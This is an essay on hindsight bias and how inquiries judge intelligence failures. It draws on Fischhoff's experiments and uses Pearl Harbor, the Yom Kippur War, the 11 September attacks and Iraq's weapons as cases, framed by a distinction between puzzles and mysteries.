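In the first, 547 students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 or a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four got a false ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha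 war among English-speaking students.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 such comparisons across the events, the students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The four probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the average probability rose from about 25 percent to about 36. Heuer writes that knowing the outcome roughly doubled its perceived probability, but in Fischhoff's calculation the odds doubled, not the probability.

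The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1, and those who knew no ending rated it 4.3.

The other two experiments are closer to what an inquiry has to do. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked another 94 to guess what students who didn't know the ending had said, and those guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to ignore the outcome had little effect.

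Some of the rise could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour. If the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise, from 50 percent to 57 if every mix was equally likely at the start. The new estimate is better for predicting the sixth ball, but nobody could have known to make it before the fifth was drawn. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their research review *Hindsight Bias*, similarly say that using what the outcome taught is sensible when planning the next decision but an error when judging someone who had to decide without it.

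Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students for the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or an agreement on a joint space programme. Afterwards, without warning, they asked 119 of these students to recall or reconstruct their probabilities, and then to say which events had happened. For events that the students believed had happened, 67 percent of those asked after about two weeks mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Among those asked after three to six months, 84 percent did.

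The effect was much weaker for events that hadn't happened. Only 57 percent of the students remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they actually had, close to what chance would produce, and, contrary to Heuer's summary, the share didn't grow with time. Even so, the students forgot most of their surprises. They believed that about a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But in the forecasts they remembered, hardly any of the events they had rated unlikely had happened, so they had little reason to think they needed to improve.

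### How large the effect is

Two reviews have pooled the later studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 of them and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The reviews nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65 percent of people who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task, and that in some conditions it would change nobody's.

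Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, also looked at depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so the two failures may be a single experiment.

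The bias also has three parts that don't always occur together. Roese and Vohs distinguish misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories shifted towards the outcome as usual, but participants rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable after learning it than before.

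The bias is probably real but moderate. It could make a 25 percent chance look like 36 percent, but it couldn't on its own make a 5 percent chance look obvious. But students who have read 150 words may not judge the way investigators do. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is stronger when people can tell a better story about an outcome, and a good commission report tells a well-constructed one.

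### The outcome selects the signals

Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his first research on hindsight. Wohlstetter, a historian, showed how critics came to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but before it the signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Gladwell adds that in the week before the attack the fleet had checked seven reports of Japanese submarines in the area, all of them false.

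To illustrate noise, Gladwell cites a Senate report on the 11 September attacks, which said that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 outstanding and unassigned leads dating back to 1995. He thought that probably no more than a few hundred of them were useful. His estimate is a guess, but it is good enough to use in an invented example.

Suppose 300 of the 68,000 leads are useful, and the bureau has a screen that catches 90 percent of the useful leads and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the rest. This screen is probably better than anything the bureau had, but it would flag 270 useful leads and 3,385 useless ones. Only about 7 percent of the flagged leads would be useful, so an agent who followed one up would usually be wasting time.

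After an attack, investigators can search the same files for the attackers' names, which they know only because of the attack. They may find half a dozen relevant leads in an afternoon and wonder how anybody could have overlooked them. Before the attack, those six leads were somewhere among 3,655 flagged ones, or among the 30 useful leads that the screen had missed.

The example doesn't show that the job was hopeless. The screen removes nearly 95 percent of the leads. If each remaining lead takes two days to check, about thirty agents could check them all in a year. A country that had just lost thousands of people might reasonably ask why nobody had assigned thirty agents. The workload also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of the useless leads instead of 5 percent, there would be only 947 flags, and more than a quarter of them would be useful.

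The same kind of selection distorts how forecasts are judged. Suppose analysts give each of 200 threats a 5 percent chance, and ten of them come true. The forecasts were exactly right as a set, but an inquiry that studies only the ten disasters will find ten probabilities that look far too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) derives this result for forecasts in general and uses shop sales as an example. Every item that didn't sell on a given day was "unavoidably over-forecasted", however good the forecasting method.

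*The Cell*, which Gladwell criticises, is a book about the 11 September plot. It makes the August 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Nairobi look foreseeable in hindsight. Nine months earlier, a man who worked for one of bin Laden's companies had walked into the embassy and described a plot to blow it up. His warning was less credible than it now seems, because he had failed a lie detector test and had told similar, groundless stories at other embassies in Africa.

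### Why inquiries prefer puzzles

Governments set up inquiries to find out what went wrong and recommend changes. If an inquiry concluded that analysts had reasonably put the chance of an event at 20 percent and the event then happened, almost nobody would be satisfied. An inquiry can find and recommend much more when the failure was an unsolved puzzle. If one agency had information that another needed, the inquiry can name the person who didn't pass it on and propose an office to make sure such information gets passed on next time.

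Inquiries after intelligence failures often propose new offices. Cooper (2005), in *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, notes that investigations in the previous few years had usually recommended reorganising the agencies and centralising power. Cooper thought the most serious problems lay in the analysts' habits and practices, which reorganisation was unlikely to change.

In Gladwell's account, these reorganisations alternate between curbing rivalry and encouraging it. After Pearl Harbor, Washington blamed rivalry between the army and navy and centralised intelligence. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the psychologist Irving Janis blamed a small group of advisers who agreed with one another too easily, and rivalry came back into favour. After 11 September, Senator Richard Shelby blamed rivalry again. Each diagnosis may have been right about its own disaster, but investigators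 of one disaster have little reason to ask which others the existing arrangement had prevented.

People also find it easier to blame a person than a situation. Roese and Vohs cite research showing that people's first explanation tends to involve somebody's deliberate acts. They also describe the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people can see how many causes might lead to many different futures, but trace a single past outcome to a few causes or just one. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where somebody starting at the entrance could have got lost.

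Courts can make the same mistake. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) discusses the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The date of an earthquake is a mystery, but the prosecution argued more narrowly that the experts had reassured residents without good grounds. Whether they had done so is a puzzle. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014.

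People also want the question to be a puzzle before the event. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, insisted that war was not imminent. He later told the commission investigating the surprise that the chief of staff needed a "clear and unambiguous estimate" because he had to make clear decisions. Gladwell thinks politicians and the public want to believe that an enemy's intentions are "a puzzle that intelligence services can piece together". An analyst who gives them definite answers will seem impressive until the first big mistake.

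### When the failure was real

Hindsight bias doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable. If an inquiry decides that the evidence supported a 70 percent chance of attack, its members may be overestimating by ten or twenty points, but even a 50 percent chance should have alarmed somebody. The people under investigation also have a motive to err in the other direction. Roese and Vohs point out that saying "I never could have seen it coming" after a debacle absolves the speaker. In several studies people showed less hindsight bias about bad outcomes, and one explanation is that this happens when they had some control over the outcome. An official who calls everything a mystery may be making an honest point about uncertainty or just avoiding blame.

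Gladwell is too generous to Israeli intelligence when he writes that Egypt's and Syria's intentions "didn't form a pattern" until they attacked. By early October the two governments had a plan and a date, so much of the question was a puzzle, and the source who telephoned at four in the morning had most of the answer. Israel had the information, although it also had good reasons to doubt him.

Even if the source is left out, a low probability of war doesn't excuse doing nothing. Nineteen Egyptian mobilisations had passed without war and the twentieth led to one, so a crude estimate of the chance that a mobilisation meant war is about one in twenty. If being caught unprepared was more than twenty times as bad as calling up the reserves unnecessarily, Israel should have called them up. Gladwell's best reply is that mobilising might itself have provoked a war. That objection is serious, but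 it concerns the harm that acting could do, which an inquiry can examine without pretending that the attack was predictable.

The historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, whom Gladwell quotes, criticized Zeira's office on better grounds. They blamed it for the "supreme confidence" with which it told the prime minister and the chief of staff that there would be no war, rather than for believing that Egypt would not attack. That fault was visible on 5 October. An analyst who says there is no chance of war when the evidence supports one chance in ten has made a mistake even if no war follows.

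In Nairobi, too, the embassy had a problem that didn't depend on the informer. An engineer could have determined at any time whether the building would withstand a truck bomb, and the ambassador, Prudence Bushnell, had begged Washington for better security. Gladwell replies that there were bomb warnings in Africa all the time, but frequent warnings are a reason to strengthen a building.

Negligence law makes a similar distinction. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, many legal systems require both that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. Hindsight directly distorts judgements of foreseeability. Judgements about breach of duty are safer, because the court can compare what the defendant did with the rules in force at the time. If an agency's rules required an officer to pass on a suspect's name and the officer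 didn't, that was a failure whether or not the suspect ever did anything.

### Better post-mortems

Telling investigators about hindsight bias is unlikely to help much. Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists briefed people on the bias and asked them to correct for it, but they couldn't. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, says that warnings have no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found as much hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it, by whatever method, as in those that didn't. The main exception is Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022), which tested a short prompt for jurors. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* reports that the prompt significantly reduced the bias when jurors received it before hearing the evidence. The result is promising, but it is one study against a long record of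 failures, and commission members already know the outcome when they are appointed.

Analysts can write down their forecasts, with a date and a number. Somebody then has to keep the record and look at it, because Fischhoff and Beyth found about as much bias in students who had made predictions as in students who only guessed afterwards what they would have predicted. When Heuer tried to repeat the experiment on CIA analysts, he could find only a few who had ever given numerical estimates of events with a clear outcome, and his results were not clear-cut. A written record prevents false memories of the forecast, but a reader can still think the number should have been higher.

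For that judgement, Fischhoff's retrospective suggests that it "might help" to have people reconstruct how things looked at the time. One method is to explain how a different outcome could have come about. In one study, physicians gave a reason why each of several diagnoses might have been correct, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, which seems to conflict with the finding of Guilbault and colleagues unless the other methods in the pooled studies were much worse. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. Heuer's version for overseers is to ask whether the opposite outcome, had it happened, would have been predictable from the same information.

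The order in which people make these judgments may matter too. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged how likely an outcome had been twice, once with hindsight and once as if they didn't know the outcome. Two weeks later, those who had made the hindsight judgment last gave the true outcome an average probability of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had made it first. An inquiry could apply this by reading the reports in the order they arrived, including those that proved false, and writing down a probability at each date before going on to the next.

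Reviewers who don't know the ending would be better still. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case based on a real homicide inquiry. One version ended in a homicide, another in a suicide, and in the third nothing bad happened. A commission could do the same with an obscure case by changing the names, but reviewers would still recognize a case as famous as Pearl Harbor.

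An AI model can assess old evidence without knowing the outcome, which a commissioner can't do. *Hindcast* (2026) tests AI forecasters on questions from closed prediction markets and lets them search only an archive of Reddit posts up to a chosen date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that even a seemingly harmless search for a company's share price can bring up an article that gives the result and creates an illusion of skill, although its own checks found that such leaks made no material difference to its scores. An intelligence agency could run a similar test on its old reports, provided that the model's training had stopped before the event. The result would show what a careful reader could have concluded from the files, but it might not be fair to expect the same conclusion from an analyst who had many other reports to read.

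Inquiries also need to study false alarms and successes. Gladwell illustrates what happens otherwise with an experiment by the psychologist David Rosenhan, who reported in the 1970s that he had sent eight sane people to psychiatric hospitals and that the staff never found them out. He then told another hospital to expect more impostors over the next three months. Its staff identified 41 of 193 new patients as almost certainly sane, but Rosenhan had sent nobody. (The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found serious discrepancies in his account of the first part, so it is safer as an illustration than as evidence.)

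Such comparisons need case studies of both successes and failures. In his 2005 foreword to Cooper's study, Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote that no adequate body of them existed, particularly since the Cold War, and that secrecy would make them harder to use. For the Yom Kippur War, the obvious cases to compare are the autumn of 1971, December 1972 and the spring of 1973, when Egypt also mobilised and no war followed. If Israeli intelligence was just as certain then that there would be no war, it made the same mistake as in October 1973, even though its forecasts turned out to be right.

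## Puzzles and mysteries in the inquiries into 11 September and Iraq

In September 2001 the American intelligence agencies missed an imminent attack, and in October 2002 they reported Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Each failure involved several questions, some of them puzzles and some mysteries. An inquiry can reasonably blame an agency for not finding an answer only if the answer existed and somebody could have obtained it. For a mystery, an inquiry can only judge whether analysts framed the question sensibly and gave sensible odds.

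### What there was to find before 11 September

The clearest puzzle was where to find Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes how the National Security Agency studied communications linked to a "Khalid" and a "Nawaf" in late 1999 and suspected that the two belonged to "an operational cadre". In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. He and his companions then flew to Bangkok, but the warning reached the city too late for anyone to follow them. On 15 January he and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

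By that spring, as Treverton notes, both hijackers were living in San Diego under their own names. California's motor-vehicle records listed their real addresses. In March the CIA received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but nobody acted on it. The CIA did not put either man on the watchlist or tell the FBI about their visas.

The search began in August 2001, after an FBI analyst working at the CIA reviewed the old cables in her free time. On 22 August immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. According to the 9/11 Commission, a colleague then asked the FBI's New York office to find him but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local databases and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September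 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

A more experienced agent investigating the bombing of the American destroyer *Cole* had asked to join the search. The colleague told him that the "wall" between intelligence work and criminal investigation forbade it. She had misunderstood the rules. He could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already agreed to release its information. This criticism depends little on hindsight, because she could have checked the rules in August 2001.

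Another puzzle was what Zacarias Moussaoui was doing in Minnesota. On 13 August he began training on a Boeing 747 simulator, although he knew little about flying. FBI agents in Minneapolis learned that he held jihadist beliefs and could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agents wanted to search his laptop, but to get an intelligence warrant they had to show that he was working for a foreign power, and headquarters thought they could not.

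Ahmed Ressam, whom a customs officer had caught in December 1999 with explosives intended for Los Angeles airport, was by then cooperating with investigators. After the attacks he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. The British government also received intelligence on 13 September that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp. The 9/11 Commission concluded that either fact would have ended the dispute over the warrant. Investigators could have removed most of the uncertainty about Moussaoui's links to al Qaeda with little effort, by showing Ressam a photograph.

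The Phoenix memo came less close to identifying the plot than it later seemed. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and recommended listing the schools, contacting them and checking applicants' visas. But he was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. The Commission did not believe that following his advice would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Fishbein and Treverton are similarly cautious, writing only that wider discussion of the memo might have drawn far more attention to it.

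The plot as a whole was also a puzzle, since its leaders could have described it, but their description would have changed over time. The Lawrence Journal-World's *9-11 commission says plot initially involved 10 planes* reports an early version much larger than the final one. According to *Staff Statement 16*, a paper by the Commission's staff, bin Laden cancelled a Southeast Asian half of the operation in spring 2000. A spy who had copied the early plan would have learned about a different attack from the one carried out.

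| Question in August 2001 | Kind | Who could have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Where were Mihdhar and Hazmi? | Puzzle | The two men, or anyone who traced their records |
| Did Moussaoui have links to al Qaeda? | Puzzle | Moussaoui and, in part, Ressam |
| Was al Qaeda planning to crash airliners in the United States? | Puzzle | The plot's leaders |
| Would the attack go ahead as planned? | Mystery | Nobody, though the leaders knew what they intended |
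| What would the plotters do if airport security improved? | Mystery | Nobody |

The last question matters because the hijackers had designed their plan to exploit gaps in airline security. If the airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors in July, al Qaeda might have given up, waited or attacked something else. Its leaders had no reason to decide in advance which of these they would do.

Investigators did not solve every puzzle even after the attacks. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised them, told interrogators in American custody why the two men had gone to California, but the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* still says that the reason is not known for certain.

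### What the inquiries concluded

Senator Richard Shelby, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, added his own report to Congress's inquiry in December 2002. He thought the most fundamental problem was the agencies' inability to "connect the dots". This is a fair description of the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi. If the National Security Agency had checked its own database, it would have found that "Nawaf" was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi. The State Department could then have found that he and Mihdhar had obtained visas in Jeddah at almost the same time. The National Security Agency didn't check because it saw its job as answering requests, and no other agency had asked it to look.

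A puzzle is a poor description of the 11 September plot as a whole, because analysts could not have assembled the plot from the pieces available. Somebody who had connected Mihdhar, Hazmi, Moussaoui and the Phoenix memo would have known that suspected extremists were in the country and that one of them badly wanted to fly a large jet. That would have justified an urgent investigation, but it would not have revealed the date or the targets. The threat reports that alarmed officials in the summer of 2001 would not have revealed them either, since most pointed overseas and few gave a time, place or method. Even after seeing the files and knowing the outcome, the 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether those reports had anything to do with the attacks.

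The 9/11 Commission treated "connecting the dots", "watchlisting" and "information sharing" as labels for symptoms, and identified underlying failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its strongest findings concern management. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct the tracking of the men who left Kuala Lumpur. The CIA's head of operations said that everyone involved was responsible. On 14 January 2000 the unit told its superiors that officials were still tracking the men, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was.

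Several people had imagined something like the 11 September attacks, so the phrase "failure of imagination" is misleading. In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios, but thought it unlikely because dead hijackers could not negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it because they thought it unrealistic and a distraction from the main exercise, which was about a war in Korea. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which a Learjet full of explosives headed for Washington. He attributed his concern more to Tom Clancy's novels than to any warning from the intelligence agencies.

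The 9/11 Commission describes most of these cases itself, but it mainly criticises the failure to turn the scenarios into routine work. Since Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed a method for guarding against surprise attack. They would think about how an enemy might strike, identify the telltale signs, collect information on those signs and arrange defences against the worst possibilities. The Commission writes that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried", as the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied them to aircraft used as weapons.

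That complaint is about how the agencies framed a mystery, and it is fair because analysts can follow the method without knowing what will happen. The agencies' record on national estimates supports it. In 1995 they predicted attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. Their 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, although the agencies had learned by then that he ran his own terrorist group. They produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks, and the head of the Counterterrorist Center's new branch for strategic assessment started work on 10 September 2001.

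The Commission is less convincing about what the method would have revealed. It believes that analysts who looked at the problem from al Qaeda's side would soon have noticed how hard it was to find a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and could then have made flight training an indicator. But the Commission chose this example knowing which indicator had mattered, whereas analysts in 1999 would have had to consider truck bombs, boats, poisons and small aircraft as well, each with its own indicators. Flight training was also a weak sign on its own, because people from the Middle East often attended American flight schools, as the aviation authorities pointed out in September 2001.

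A supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. Headquarters replied that this was not going to happen. The supervisor had no intelligence about such a plan, and he had just admitted that he wanted to get people at headquarters "spun up", so the exchange is less damning than it looks.

### The reforms and their critics

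In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, which had previously been part of the CIA director's job. It also wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law, so that people from different agencies would work on terrorism together. The FBI set up a directorate of intelligence and later a national security branch.

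The idea of a separate director long predated the failure it was meant to correct. Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, traces it to the Eisenhower administration, whose advisory board suggested that the government might eventually have to separate the post from the CIA. James Schlesinger, a budget official, floated a "director of national intelligence" in 1971. Zelikow had been the Commission's executive director, and in his account the reform looks like the end of a long argument over who should control budgets and set priorities, which may have been a good reason to adopt it but was not the reason the public heard.

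Several critics said that the Commission's recommendations did not follow from its narrative. A Hoover Institution essay published six years after the attacks praises the narrative but says that the commissioners drafted their recommendations in the last few weeks. Paul Pillar's *Unintelligent Design*, in The National Interest, argues that an "ill-conceived" reorganisation became law because of public anger. Pillar had been deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center in the 1990s, so he had a stake in the matter. In the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a former CIA officer complained that the Commission sometimes seemed to prefer new bureaucratic relationships to practical changes in operations, and questioned the need for a new director.

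Putting the agencies under one director helps mainly with puzzles whose pieces lie in different offices. It could make mysteries harder, because it may discourage the separate analyses by several agencies that Nye wanted. The Hoover Institution essay warns that a director personally accountable for everything the president reads may prefer safe judgements in the middle. But it reports that, so far, agencies other than the CIA had begun contributing to the president's daily briefing, and the new counterterrorism centre had increased serious competition among analysts. The essay predicts that well-designed reforms would improve intelligence by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. There is no scale for measuring this, but the figure is a useful contrast with what politicians were promising.

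Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote the best-known dissent. In a newspaper review in August 2004, he argued that effective action against something that has never happened before is almost impossible. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his later book, he found the Commission's analysis superficial. He thought it had exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected both research on surprise attacks and the experience of countries that had fought terrorism for longer. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long similarly argued that the Commission's theory of intelligence failure was too shallow to support its reforms.

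Posner's argument works well against the claim that somebody should have foreseen the attack in the form it took. It is much weaker against the findings about Mihdhar and Hazmi, because looking for a named suspect who has entered the country is ordinary police work, and the FBI had done it many times.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, blamed the agencies' organisation, which she thought they could have fixed. She counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence in a dozen studies published between the end of the Cold War and the attacks, and found that about four fifths had led to no action. Zegart, Rovner and Long (2006), in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, debated whether this amounted to an "adaptation failure". The inaction was a failure only if the recommendations were good, and some would not have helped to find two men in San Diego. Still, her explanation fits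 the documented errors better than Posner's, because those errors mostly involved people who had a piece of information and no clear duty to pass it on.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disagreed with much of this debate. In a 2013 book, he argued that broad strategic warnings, however imaginative, rarely prevent attacks, and that governments act when they receive precise, tactical warning and their leaders are willing to listen. Dahl compared failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway and the FBI's use of an informant to stop a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks. Including successes gave his study an advantage over the official inquiries, which had mostly studied failures.

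Events before the attacks fit his argument fairly well. In the summer of 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, thought "the system was blinking red", yet American airports did not tighten their checkpoints and most FBI field offices noticed nothing unusual. The 9/11 Commission contrasts this with December 1999, when Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists and a customs officer caught Ressam. Every television channel carried the news. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, shared a great deal, and information from the intelligence agencies reached local police and airport managers who had not seen such material before. Officials had a particular suspect to worry about, though they were already nervous about computers failing at the millennium.

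Dahl's theory makes the puzzles more important than the Commission's talk of imagination implies. But an agency seeking precise warnings must decide which groups to infiltrate before it knows which will attack. That decision depends on a judgement about a mystery, and the neglected national estimates should have informed it.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. They wrote it in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were soon to vote on a war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003 a large American team searched the country. The team's head, Charles Duelfer, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

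Writing the following month, Fishbein and Treverton called the question of Iraq's weapons a classic puzzle, like the number of Soviet missiles. They were right, because the weapons either existed or didn't, and some officials in Baghdad knew the answer. Other questions about Iraq were mysteries, including whether Saddam Hussein would rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended and what would happen to the country if he fell.

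In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had advised the CIA, reviewed three official inquiries into the puzzle. The Senate intelligence committee found in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. The same month a British committee under Lord Butler found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. The third inquiry, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman, an appeals judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The commission was balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers.

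The analysts were "dead wrong", but that doesn't show that they had reasoned badly. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) explains that "intelligence failure" can mean either that an estimate doesn't match what people later discover or that the work falls short of what anyone could expect from good intelligence. He thinks critics often assume that a wrong answer must have come from a bad procedure.

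The inquiries also found bad procedure. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question directly. Anyone could have said in 2002 that this was too little support for a confident judgement. The people who removed warnings from the British dossier had read them, so that fault could also have been recognised at the time.

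Jervis also calls Iraq a failure of collection, because the evidence was scattered, ambiguous and often misleading. The United States might have had better sources if it had made recruiting them a priority in the 1990s. But he doubts that anybody can say whether the collection was worse than usual against a closed government that was hiding things.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away, which provided a new way to collect information. They visited hundreds of sites before the invasion and found no stockpiles, but the agencies did not withdraw their estimate. One empty warehouse proves little, since the owner may have moved the contents, but a series of empty warehouses where analysts expected weapons should have made them less confident. Jervis lists ignoring "the diagnostic value of absent evidence" among the common faults of intelligence work.

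### Saddam's reasons

In Smithsonian, Treverton suggests that the agencies got the answer wrong because they treated the question of Iraq's weapons as a puzzle. If they had treated it as a mystery, they might have thought less about technical details and more about Saddam. They might have asked whether he feared his neighbours more than he feared the United States, and whether this could lead him to boast of weapons he did not have.

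Duelfer's findings partly support this idea. He reported that Saddam saw Iran as his main enemy and wanted to keep Iran in doubt about Iraq's weapons while persuading the United Nations to lift sanctions. But "boast" is too strong, because Iraq officially denied having any banned weapons in December 2002. Duelfer also relied heavily on interviews with Saddam and his aides in captivity, who had their own reasons for giving the accounts they did. Treverton was writing in 2007, when this explanation was already well known.

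His suggestion is sensible, but whether Saddam was bluffing in 2002 is still a puzzle rather than a mystery, because the question already had an answer and Saddam knew it. Asking about Saddam's motives is a way to find another explanation for the same evidence, which is a normal part of solving a puzzle.

An invented calculation shows how much it might have helped. Suppose analysts begin with a 70 percent chance that Iraq has banned weapons, since it used chemical weapons in the 1980s. They then consider its long obstruction of inspectors. They put the chance of such obstruction at 90 percent if Iraq has the weapons, and at 15 percent if it does not, because they cannot see why it would obstruct inspectors in that case. The obstruction is then six times as likely if Iraq has the weapons, which raises the estimate to 93 percent.

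Now somebody suggests that Saddam is bluffing. The analysts decide that an unarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 60 percent of the time, so the obstruction is only one and a half times as likely if Iraq is armed. Their estimate falls to 78 percent. They are much less confident than before, but they still think Iraq is probably armed. An innocent explanation can at most make the evidence worthless, so even if they thought Saddam would obstruct inspectors equally often in both cases, their estimate would only return to 70 percent.

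New facts could have done that. Suppose the inspectors then search the most suspicious sites and find nothing, which would happen 30 percent of the time if Iraq had weapons and always if it didn't. The estimate falls from 78 percent to about 51. The searches lower the estimate more than thinking about Saddam did, as one would expect with a puzzle. But the two work best together, because an analyst who had never considered a bluff would still be at about 81 percent after the same searches.

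Jervis reaches a similar conclusion about the real case. He accepts that the analysts made significant errors, but argues that correcting them would have led the analysts to make less certain judgements "rather than to reach fundamentally different conclusions". At several points, he says, their view explained the information better than the alternative that turned out to be true. He also rejects the common explanation that pressure from the Bush administration produced the estimate.

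The dissents in the estimate mostly support Jervis. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Jervis's argument is weaker on the nuclear question, which mattered most to the case for war, because a substantially different conclusion was available. On the other weapons, an inquiry could fairly have expected analysts to write in October 2002 that Iraq "probably" had them, rather than that it "has" them, but not to conclude that it had none.

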